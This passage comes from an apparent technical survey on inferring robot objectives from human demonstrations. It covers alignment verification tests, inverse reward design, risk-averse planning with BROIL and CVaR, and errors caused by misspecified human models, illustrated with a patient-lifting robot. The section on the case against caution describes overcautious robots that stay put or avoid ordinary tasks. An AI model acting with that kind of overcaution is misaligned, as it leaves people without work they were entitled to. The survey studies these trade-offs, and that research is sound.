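| One action in a chosen state | Which action is better there | Why it is better, and what to do afterwards |
| A critique of the robot's own attempt | Which parts the person dislikes | What the person would have done instead |
| A full demonstration from a chosen start | A whole series of choices | What to do in states the person avoids |
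| A demonstration in a changed environment | Differences between rewards that look identical in the usual environment | Differences that don't show in any available environment |
| A demonstration with a named feature in mind | Whether the person cares about the feature or had neglected it | Anything missing from the robot's list of features |

People can't always answer the most precise question. A nurse could guide a lifting robot's arm through a lift or point out where a lift went wrong, but couldn't say which motor torques to apply in a particular position. The robot should probably ask for full demonstrations and critiques, even if a calculation shows that asking for a single action would be more informative.

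### When the human questions the robot

The nurse may also want to test the robot, especially if someone else trained it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare such a test, a short set of questions that any robot must pass, to a driving test. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy's expected return is within ε of the best possible under the tester's reward function. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

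The test doesn't have to discover the robot's exact weights, only whether they lead to the right decisions. A slow lift has 2 units less bending than a quick one and takes 2 units longer. If the tester prefers the slow lift, the robot's weights have to satisfy

$$-2\,w_{\text{bending}}+2\,w_{\text{time}}>0$$

This holds whenever the robot penalises bending more than time, whatever the exact numbers. To check this, the tester only needs to ask the robot which lift it prefers. For a larger task, the tester writes one such inequality for every pair of a best action and a worse action in every state, then removes those that follow from the rest. A robot that satisfies the remaining inequalities is exactly aligned in that environment.

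The inequality has to be "more than 0" rather than "at least 0", because a robot with zero weight on everything would satisfy the weaker version. Such a robot ranks all actions equally, so it might do anything.

In one example, a robot on an island has to reach a goal worth 50. Each land cell it crosses subtracts 1 and each water cell subtracts 50. Two questions are enough: whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to walking over more land, and whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water.

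The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the robot shares the tester's features and that it acts optimally for the reward function its answers describe. Without the second assumption, the tester can only watch what the robot does, and Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. A robot that picks the right action 99% of the time would have an 82% chance of passing 20 checks in the same state.

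Most people can't write down their own reward function. A program can instead ask them which of two recorded behaviours they prefer, and use the answers to build a test for robots. On a simulated driving task with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is far too low to approve a robot for use with patients, though this was only a first attempt.

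Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build any environment, and see the robot's entire policy in it, needs only two environments to check ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards. The proof uses the fact that two reward functions can't lead to very different results if they are close enough in every state, which means within 0.005 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the tester designs the environments to expose the reward and the reward depends only on the state. No hospital could run this test, because it can't build any environment it wants.

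Later work has moved away from a single true reward function. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) provides guarantees over a population of proxies, which are imperfect stand-ins for what people want. The guarantees don't show that these proxies capture human intentions, so someone still has to choose the population well.

Other tests examine behaviour directly. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes four jobs for a human checker: choosing the better of two attempts, scoring an attempt moment by moment, watching the robot and taking over when necessary, and judging whether a generated recording shows the outcome the real robot would have reached. These checks work for any task, even if the robot has no reward function. But they cover only the behaviour the person sees, while a test of the reward function can, under its assumptions, cover behaviour nobody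 has seen.

### The questions a robot cannot think to ask

A robot can ask only about uncertainty that it can represent. If the lifting robot has no feature for a patient's drip tube, the VaR of its loss can still be zero in every state, and the nurse will then stop demonstrating. ActiveVaR and PAC-EIG won't generate questions about the tube, and a targeted explanation can't mention it. Testing the robot doesn't help either if the test questions use only features that the robot and the tester share.

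The best reply is that the robot can detect when its features fail to explain what a person does. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person physically corrects a robot during a task. If the robot's features can't explain the correction, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. The person guides the arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is absent, for example from positions that stretch a dummy's tube to positions that leave it slack. The robot learns the feature from its raw measurements and adds it to the reward function. In experiments with a real arm and in a simulated user study, this took less data and generalised better than learning a whole new reward from raw measurements.

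This answers much of the objection, since the robot can notice that something is missing without knowing what it is. But it needs evidence from a person, and an ordinary demonstration may not be enough. If the nurse chooses the lift that spares the tube, the robot's model rates both lifts as equally good and treats the choice as random. A push is more revealing, because the nurse has made an effort for no benefit that the robot can measure. The nurse has to be watching, notice the tube and intervene before the robot pulls it out. The robot also can't learn the feature unless its sensors detect the tube.

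## Acting cautiously while the objective is uncertain

A robot can't always wait for an answer. In the two-route grid, the only person who knows what the red cell is may have gone home before the robot has to choose between crossing that cell and crossing ten white ones. The robot then has to act on its current posterior.

Averaged over the five earlier values of r, the penalty for a red cell, the shortcut's total penalty is equal to that of 8.4 white cells, and the detour's is always equal to that of 10. A robot that plans for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed, takes the shortcut, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour because r might be 40. A robot could also weigh the average against the worst cases.

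How cautious a robot should be depends on what is at stake. Brown and colleagues compare a car that detects an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner can carry on with little risk. In practice, many systems don't adjust their caution. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), methods that learn rewards from people's comparisons may record uncertainty during learning, but typically treat the learned reward as correct when they optimise the policy.

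### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents an early method for planning cautiously when an engineer has written the reward function. The method also applies to demonstrations, because its planner needs only a posterior over reward functions. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally will drive straight through the lava.

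Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and to interpret it in the context it was written for. The engineer chose weights that produced good behaviour in her training environment. Write w̃ for those weights, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ̃ for the average feature totals the robot collects when it follows w̃ in training. The model of the engineer is

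$$P(\tilde w\mid w)\propto e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

This applies the exponential demonstrator model to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. The better the resulting behaviour is under w, the more likely she was to write w̃.

The training environment had no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect there, just as r has none on a grid without red cells. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the zero she wrote. It can learn from her weight on grass, because changing that weight would have changed its path in training.

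The exact posterior is hard to compute because it requires a sum over all the reward functions the engineer might have written, and each one requires solving another planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One estimates the sum from a sample of those reward functions. The other has the robot follow the written reward in the training environment, treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

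### The lava experiments

The experiments used small grids. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test grids. The experiments measured how often the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The literal robot could drive onto lava because its written reward classed it as the target. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensor the engineer's reward should have relied on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

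In the hardest version, no feature identified lava. Each cell instead produced 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. The engineer took 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target cells and fitted a reward function that gave about −0.2 for grass, 0.1 for dirt and 1 for the target. The examples included no lava, so the function's output there was arbitrary. But many other weightings of the 50 measurements would have worked equally well in training, and some penalised lava heavily. The cautious robot considered these as well and avoided the lava.

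In all of these versions, the cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one. Both robots did much worse when software first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target and the engineer's reward used only the category. The literal robot did worse because the software labelled some lava cells as targets. The cautious robot did worse because the categories aren't a weighted sum of the measurements, which made it harder to find weights that matched the training behaviour. It also had to work out its uncertainty about those weights.

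The version without a lava feature partly addresses the problem of the patient's drip tube. The lifting robot can be uncertain about the tube without a "tube" feature if the tube shows up in its raw measurements and the candidate rewards can use those measurements. If earlier processing has removed that information, the robot can't recover it by acting cautiously.

### Planning for the worst

The planner in these experiments samples weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and picks the path ξ with the best worst case:

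$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Maxmin planning chooses the path whose lowest total reward, across a sample of possible reward functions, is highest. A stricter version takes the minimum separately at each step, so different reward functions can penalise different cells on the path. This version was much more reliable in preliminary tests. When the minimum is taken over the whole path, a single reward function has to give the worst case for every terrain at once, and a limited sample may not include one that does.

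A less obvious flaw of maxmin planning is that its choice depends on where the reward scale has its zero. For example, action A might be worth 5 and action B 4 under one reward function, while A is worth 9 and B 10 under another. A has the better worst case. Subtracting B's reward from both actions doesn't change which action is better under either function, but it makes B worth 0 under both and A worth 1 or −1, so B now has the better worst case. Subtracting A's reward instead would make A win. Planning for the average doesn't have this problem.

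The robot therefore needs a reference point that counts as zero reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. If the starting state counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If typical behaviour in training counts as zero, it tends to repeat that behaviour. The third option compares each path with all the other available paths. The training reference worked best. There was usually a familiar way round the lava, and they attribute the result to the similarity between the training and test grids.

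### Weighing the average against the worst cases

BROIL, the method of Brown and colleagues introduced earlier, lets the user choose a point between the two extremes. It finds the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[V^{\pi}(R)\big]$$

The first term is the policy's average value over the reward posterior, and the second is its average value under the worst 1 − α of reward functions in that posterior. Higher values are better. The robot considers only the average at λ = 1 and only the worst cases at λ = 0.

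In the two-route example with α = 0.95, the worst 5% for the shortcut is exactly the case r = 40. The costs to compare are

$$8.4\,\lambda+40\,(1-\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad 10$$

The shortcut has the lower (better) score only if λ is above 30/31.6, or about 0.95. Although λ = 0.9 seems to put most of the weight on the average, the shortcut scores 11.6 at that value, so the robot walks round.

Each reward function's probability is multiplied by λ if the function is outside the worst 5%, and by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α), with α = 0.95, if it is inside. At λ = 0.95 these multipliers are 0.95 and 1.95, so the worst cases count about twice as much as the others. At λ = 0.5 they count 21 times as much.

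CVaR also avoids a mistake that planners can make when they subtract a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Suppose one action is certainly worth −10, and another is worth 0 or 20 under two equally likely reward functions. The second action has an average of 10 and a variance of 100, so if the planner subtracts the whole variance, that action scores −90 and the robot chooses the certain −10, even though the second action is better under both reward functions. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, warns that a robot with a large enough variance penalty may prefer a harmful action whose reward is certain. CVaR can't reject an action that is better under every reward function, because that action's worst cases are better too.

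### Why CVaR is easier to optimise than VaR

The VaR bound on policy loss measures the risk of a policy the robot already has. Choosing a policy to optimise VaR is much harder, because it means deciding which 5% of the sampled reward functions to ignore. With 1,000 samples, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to pick those 50. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

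CVaR doesn't require that choice, because it has an equivalent definition. If the sampled reward functions have probabilities pᵢ and give the policy values Vᵢ, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\max(0,\;\sigma-V_i)\right)$$

Here σ is a trial threshold, and the sum is the average shortfall below it. For the shortcut, σ = −12 leaves a shortfall of 28 with probability 0.05, and the formula correctly gives −12 − 28 = −40. A threshold of −8 gives −52, which is lower, so it does not achieve the maximum.

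BROIL searches over u(s, a), the discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s, rather than over policies directly. The value under each reward function is linear in these numbers. For the numbers to be physically possible, visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, which is also a linear constraint. Each shortfall becomes an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least σ − Vᵢ. The problem is then a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. In each state, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its u(s, a).

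Brown and colleagues solved the problem on a grid with 3,600 states in an average of two minutes on a laptop. That excludes the time to sample the posterior, which usually takes longer.

### Tests of BROIL

The first test uses only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory owns machines that age through four stages, and at each stage it can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance, which grows with age, of being very expensive. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. The policy never replaced parts at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in the middle two stages. Policies for values of λ in between gave up a small amount of average return for a large improvement in the worst cases.

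The second test is a grid of red and white cells much like the two-route example. One demonstration keeps to the white cells but doesn't cover the top right corner, where the quickest way out crosses red. The robot has to infer the weights on both colours. Even at the most cautious setting, α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell.

This happens because white cells might also have a high cost. The two-route example behaves the same way once the weights are normalised, as it did under VaR. The detour can then cost as much as 2 (if r is 4), but the shortcut never costs more than 0.98, so the cautious choice is the shortcut through the red cell.

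As an alternative, Brown and colleagues subtract the demonstrator's return from the robot's under the same reward function. If white cells carry a large penalty, the demonstrator incurred it too, so they count less against the robot. Red cells count in full because the demonstrator never entered one. With this version, the robot avoided red cells completely at λ = 0 and accepted shortcuts as λ increased. Subtracting the demonstrator's return is the same remedy as the training reference point in inverse reward design.

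The remedy reduces the problem in the two-route example but does not remove it. BROIL can randomise between actions, and with normalised weights and λ = 0 its best policy takes the shortcut with probability 10/11, which makes the expected cost 0.91 whatever r is. Subtracting the cost of the demonstrator's four white cells lowers that probability to 6/11. The robot would still cross the red cell more often than not, because the detour is six cells longer than the demonstrated walk.

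Randomising limits a robot's expected loss under every reward function, but that expectation is averaged over the robot's own random choices. If the red cell is an open stairwell, a robot that crosses it six times out of eleven will soon fall in. Protecting against this on every run requires forbidding randomisation or measuring risk differently.

Two older methods did worse on this grid. A maxmin method that matches the demonstrator's feature totals always avoided red, but it acted so randomly that it didn't always finish quickly. Maximum entropy IRL, which matches the same totals but isn't risk-averse, sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit.

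### Continuous control

A linear program needs a list of states and a model of what each action does. For robots with neither, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, optimise the same objective by trial and error. Their method, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the recordings under every sampled reward function.
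3. Find the threshold σ, and so the reward functions under which the policy does worst.
4. Adjust the policy to make well-scoring actions more likely, giving those reward functions the extra weight described above.

The method needs more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning but no more recordings.

In one test, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region. The reward for crossing was 40 or 50 with total probability 0.7, 0 with probability 0.2, −40 with probability 0.05 and −500 with probability 0.05, for an average of +5. With high λ the robot went straight through, and with low λ it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided the region. At λ = 0, training concentrated on so few reward functions that it became unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 both on average and in the worst cases.

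Javed and colleagues then learned the posterior from people's comparisons between demonstrations. One robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and had only three comparisons to learn from. A robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps at arm's target | Steps in unknown region |
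|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Best-guess reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

Caution made the rubbish robot more productive as well as safer. The average reward gave roughly equal weight to picking up rubbish and staying inside the border, so a robot maximizing it had little reason to collect rubbish. The cautious robot also had to do well under some plausible reward functions that gave no credit for staying inside, so it collected rubbish. In the arm task, caution clearly helped the robot avoid the unknown region, but the time at the target varied so much between episodes that 102.0 and 94.5 are hard to tell apart.

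These comparisons favour PG-BROIL in how λ was chosen. Javed and colleagues used λ values of 0.8 for rubbish, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for a boxing video game, and for rubbish and boxing they report the best value they tried. A robot at work can't choose λ this way, because it would need the true objective to score the results.

### What caution costs

Recent results suggest that the price depends heavily on the quality of the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues planned for both the average reward and the worst 10% in their grid worlds, using each of their three approximations of the posterior. Scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best one, and the last two columns use the posterior from the long random walk:

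| Posterior used for planning | Planned for | True reward | Average reward | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long random walk | Average | 75 | 112 | 60 |
| Long random walk | Worst 10% | 76 | 108 | 62 |
| Neural network | Average | 71 | 106 | 49 |
| Neural network | Worst 10% | 67 | 90 | 50 |
| AVRIL | Average | −22 | 5 | −86 |
| AVRIL | Worst 10% | 37 | 27 | 14 |

Caution changed little with the best posterior. With the neural network, it lowered average performance by 17 points but improved the worst cases by less than one point. With AVRIL, the overconfident older method, it improved the policy from worse than random to mediocre. So caution helped most where the posterior was least reliable, but a better posterior helped far more.

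Real robot arms have also used a mild form of caution. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person watches a robot learn and takes over when it goes wrong. For each candidate action, the robot predicts a range of returns, which include penalties for interventions and safety violations. It then picks the action with the best average over the lower part of that range. In a simulated box-arranging task, removing this rule cut the success rate by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. The range reflects uncertainty about what will happen and when the person will step in, so this is only indirect evidence about uncertain objectives.

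During learning, there is a good argument for seeking uncertainty instead of avoiding it, because a robot that always avoids the red cell never gives anyone a reason to comment on it. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty while a person is still available to compare the robot's attempts, and drops it when the comparisons run out. On simulated manipulation tasks, a robot using this method learned faster on average than one that planned without the bonus. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) combines optimism with caution. It plans using the most favourable reward function that fits the feedback so far, but uses CVaR to guard against unlucky events. Optimism about the objective is reasonable in a simulator, where a bad guess does no harm, but would be reckless when the robot is holding a patient.

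### The case against caution

The most common complaint about cautious robots is that they won't do their job. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In Liampas's grid worlds, robots with strong risk penalties stayed near their starting point, a failure he calls "blindness to success". Brown and colleagues warn that a cautious car might never merge onto a busy motorway, and cite a 2018 press report about a driverless Waymo car that had trouble merging from a slip road.

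This objection is strong against maxmin planning, where a single candidate reward can rule out an action it rates as terrible, however unlikely that candidate is. It is weaker against BROIL with a moderate λ. The paralysis may also be temporary. Liampas's robots asked questions as they went, and the loss from caution shrank abruptly once they were nearly certain of the reward. But this requires someone to answer the questions, and people may soon lose patience with a robot that has stopped working.

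A more serious problem is that the worst cases, like the VaR bound, depend heavily on the prior. If the last value of r in the two-route posterior were 80 instead of 40, the shortcut would have an average cost of 10.4, and the robot would take the detour at every λ. If the prior had never included that last value, the worst case would be 12. The robot's caution in this example therefore depends on how bad someone decided a red cell could be. That may be acceptable, since a hospital's engineers know something about how badly a lift can go, but they should know that they are making this decision.

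Brown and colleagues leave the user to set λ, with little to guide the choice. Few people would guess that λ = 0.9 is too cautious for the shortcut. People also give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies, as *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* points out, so a λ chosen by feel could make the robot more cautious than the user would want on reflection. Showing users the consequences of each λ instead of the number would help. A hospital manager can sensibly judge whether bringing the worst case down from 40 to 10 is worth going 1.6 cells further on average. A patient might judge differently, and the mathematics doesn't determine whose judgment should count.

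Caution also requires that a cautious action be available. On the grid, the robot can take a detour. A car that meets an unfamiliar object in the fast lane can brake, swerve or drive over it, and stopping on a motorway may be the most dangerous of the three. A planner that uses the current state as its reference point is built on the assumption that staying put is harmless. BROIL does not rely on that assumption, but if nobody demonstrated an emergency stop, the robot's estimate of how bad stopping is will again come from the prior. BROIL also returns a policy even if every option has an unacceptable worst case. A separate check on the size of the risk could stop a lifting robot before it touches the patient, but halfway through the lift it is too late to refuse the task. Engineers therefore have to make sure in advance that the robot has a safe position to retreat to.

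Brown and colleagues write that BROIL "does not guarantee safety" and note that financial systems still crash despite using similar measures of risk. BROIL protects only against the uncertainty in its posterior, so no value of λ will make the robot protect a drip tube that none of its candidate reward functions can represent.

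## When the robot's model of the human is wrong

The lifting robot uses its reward posterior to bound its policy loss, decide when to stop asking the human for input, and plan cautiously. That posterior depends on the robot's model of the demonstrator. If the model is wrong, the robot samples the wrong reward functions, and the bound can be far below the true loss no matter how many samples the robot draws.

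### Trusting the demonstrator too much

The simplest mistake is to set β too high. Suppose the nurse has the earlier bending-averse weights and a true β of 1, so the nurse lifts slowly 73% of the time. In any three lifts, there is an 18% chance that at least two are quick. If exactly two are quick, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives the wrong weights a probability of 0.73 and reports a 95% VaR of 1 for always lifting quickly, which equals the true loss. A robot that assumes β = 10 gives the wrong weights a probability above 0.9999 and reports a VaR of 0 for the same policy.

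Brown and Niekum tested this in their grid worlds with a simulated demonstrator that took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. When β was above 1 and no higher than 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. When β was 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss. This failure is worrying because earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators.

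If an action is worth 0.1 less than the best one, β = 10 makes it 2.7 times less likely than the best, while β = 50 makes it 148 times less likely. At β = 50, the robot's model gives mistakes so little probability that when the human acts at random, the robot infers a reward function that makes the action sensible. Raising β also tightened the bounds, so an engineer who chose β by the tightness of the bounds would pick a dangerously high value. On a ward, it is better to set β too low than too high, because a low value mostly means that the robot needs more demonstrations.

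Trinh and colleagues tested their stopping rule with different shares of suboptimal demonstrations. Its decisions about whether the robot had enough demonstrations were more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False assurances, where the robot stopped although its loss was still above the threshold, stayed below 5% only until about 20% were suboptimal. The people in their user study had average error rates of 14% and 8%, not far below 20%, and some individuals may have exceeded it.

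The number of demonstrations the robot asked for showed no clear trend as noise increased. More lifts would have helped in the example above, since slow lifts eventually outnumber quick ones whatever β the robot assumes. After 25 lifts, the chance that most are quick is under 1%, but an overconfident robot has no reason to ask for that many.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

More demonstrations don't help if the person keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the nurse cares mostly about the patient's back but is always rushed, and lifts quickly six times out of ten. With β = 1, the robot gives the wrong weights, under which time matters most, a probability of 98% after 20 lifts and above 99.99% after 50.

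*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated several such patterns by changing the equation that an ideal planner solves. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead, another overestimated their control over chance events, and another expected good outcomes too often. The robot inferred the reward while assuming the usual exponential model. Its inferences could be so bad that it would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior.

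One of their grids shows how short-sightedness causes this. It has one reward nearby and another further away, and the simulated person plans at most four steps ahead. The distant reward is more than four steps away, so the person goes to the near one, however good the distant one is. If the robot assumes the person considered both, it concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

A person's false beliefs about a machine have a similar effect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. The players generally failed to allow for gravity, so they crashed before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they were skilled pilots could conclude they were aiming for the ground short of the pad. A nurse who misjudges the momentum of a robot arm could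 mislead the lifting robot in the same way.

However, a bias can help the robot learn the human's objective if the robot's model of the human includes it. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the robot four candidate reward functions and the correct model of the driver. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the demonstration removed only 0.3% of the robot's initial uncertainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead tried to overtake off the road only when speed mattered enough to them. That demonstration removed half of the uncertainty.

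### Options the person never had

The exponential model compares the person's action with everything else they could have done, so the robot needs a list of the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when that list is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

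A wrong list can even make the robot infer the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose the nurse operates the lifting arm with a joystick that is too coarse for gentle movements. The only possible lifts bend the patient's spine by 4 or 5 units, so the nurse chooses 4. The robot can move more precisely and assumes that the nurse could have chosen 1 or 2 units as well, but it doesn't consider 5. It has two candidate reward functions, equally likely at first: one subtracts 1 for each unit of bending and the other adds 1. With β = 1, the single lift leads to these conclusions:

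| Options the robot assumes | Probability of choosing 4 if bending is bad | Probability of choosing 4 if bending is good | Robot's probability that bending is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.035 | 0.84 | 96% |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.035 | 0.26 | 88% |

With the list 1, 2 and 4, the nurse seems to have picked the worst lift available, so the robot infers that the nurse wants the patient's spine to bend. A second identical lift raises the robot's confidence in this to 99.8%. The engineers could replace this absurd candidate with one in which bending doesn't matter, but the robot would then be 90% sure, after the first lift, that the nurse doesn't care about the patient's back.

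Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in grids with lava, choosing the person's options and the robot's list of them at random. They measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. In cases like the joystick, where the person lacked the best option and the robot's list left out some of the options they did have, the average extra loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list included everything the person could do, plus a better option they didn't have, the average was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6. The median was 0 in every case, so a wrong list usually caused no extra loss, though it occasionally caused a large one.

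Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of things the person might do. In the joystick example, adding the 5-unit lift lowers the robot's confidence in the wrong answer from 96% to 88%, which isn't enough to correct it. If the person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can at least detect that the list is incomplete. Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on a safe baseline policy.

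Methods designed for clumsy demonstrators don't solve this problem. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) points out that they rank or filter demonstrations on the assumption that the data includes near-optimal behaviour. The nurse's joystick can't produce a 1-unit lift, so her demonstrations don't contain one to select.

### How much error the robot can tolerate

No demonstrator model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, and they give conditions under which the reward error stays small.

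Their negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, and the robot picks the single reward function that best fits the demonstrations. For any demonstrator model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet whose reward the robot infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

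This person follows the model except that, under their true reward function, they strongly prefer the exact actions in the recording. If the recording shows a push of 31.7 newtons, the person strongly favours forces very close to 31.7. The band is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded push is now their most likely action. The robot's model doesn't include this preference, so the robot infers a different reward from the push. A real nurse wouldn't have such a precise preference, especially not for the forces the robot happened to record, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

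The positive result needs two conditions. First, the demonstrations must be good enough that a robot with the correct model would recover the true reward exactly. Second, the probabilities of actions must be strongly log-concave in the reward weights, which roughly means that an action can't fall out of favour and then come back as a weight increases. If somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Writing ŵ for the learned weights, w* for the true ones and m for the strength of the log-concavity, the bound is

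$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat w-w^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{person}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions, averaged over the states the person visits. It is 0 if the model is correct, and halving it halves the bound on the squared error. When the reward is a weighted sum of bounded features, a small error in the weights also keeps the policy loss small.

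Log-concavity can fail even for sensible people. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They require both the person's behaviour and the robot's model to be log-concave, but nobody can check this for a person. With unlimited data, only the robot's model needs to satisfy the condition. No reward function can make the model predict the person's actions better than the person's own probabilities do, so the true reward can fit worse than the learned one by at most the model error. If the model is log-concave, a small difference in fit then implies a small distance between the learned and true weights. The exponential model satisfies the condition for one-off choices between lifts whose features differ, but not always for tasks that require planning.

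The bound is more useful as a reason to improve models than as a number to report. Hong and colleagues also bound the model error when the person discounts the future differently than the robot's model assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, that bound is 40. This allows the model to underestimate the probability of a typical action by a factor of e⁴⁰, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

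The experiments are more encouraging. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the robot's model of the human approached the demonstrator's real behaviour, both with simulated biases and with a policy trained to imitate the ten spacecraft players. But in every test the robot had to learn only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it had little chance of mistaking one preference for another.

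Skalse and Abate reach a gloomier conclusion by letting the reward be any function of the state, the action and the next state. They assume unlimited data and work out exactly which differences between the person and the model are harmless. For a robot that uses the exponential model and stays in the original environment, the results are:

| How the person differs from the model | Is the robot sure to learn the right best policies? | Is it sure to rank all policies correctly? |
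|---|---|---|
| Only β is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| The best actions are the most likely in every state, but mistakes don't follow the exponential rule | Yes | No |
| In some state, a worse action is the most likely | No | No |
| The person's discount factor, or their belief about what actions do, is slightly different | No | No |

A robot that assumes the person always acts optimally can't tolerate any of these differences. The first two rows help explain why the noise experiments went fairly well. A simulated demonstrator that takes an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise belongs in the second row, so given enough data the robot would learn which policies are best.

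Many real people don't. The spacecraft players made the same mistake repeatedly, and the rushed nurse usually chose the worse lift. Nearly everyone belongs in the last row of the table. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people don't have a constant discount factor, and discount the near future more steeply than the far future. Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny mismatch in the discount factor can produce an error of about half the maximum on their scale, if actions affect what happens next.

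These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one reward function fits the data. Skalse and Abate allow for changes to the reward function through shaping and redistribution, and even a small mismatch between the model and the human can turn these changes into real differences in reward. A short list of features rules out most of these changes. So having few features better protects the lifting robot against a slightly wrong model of the human, but makes it more likely to lack a feature for the drip tube.

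### Values and biases together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the robot can't correct its model by learning the person's biases along with their reward from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so the robot could know exactly what the nurse would do in every state and still have no evidence about what the nurse wants.

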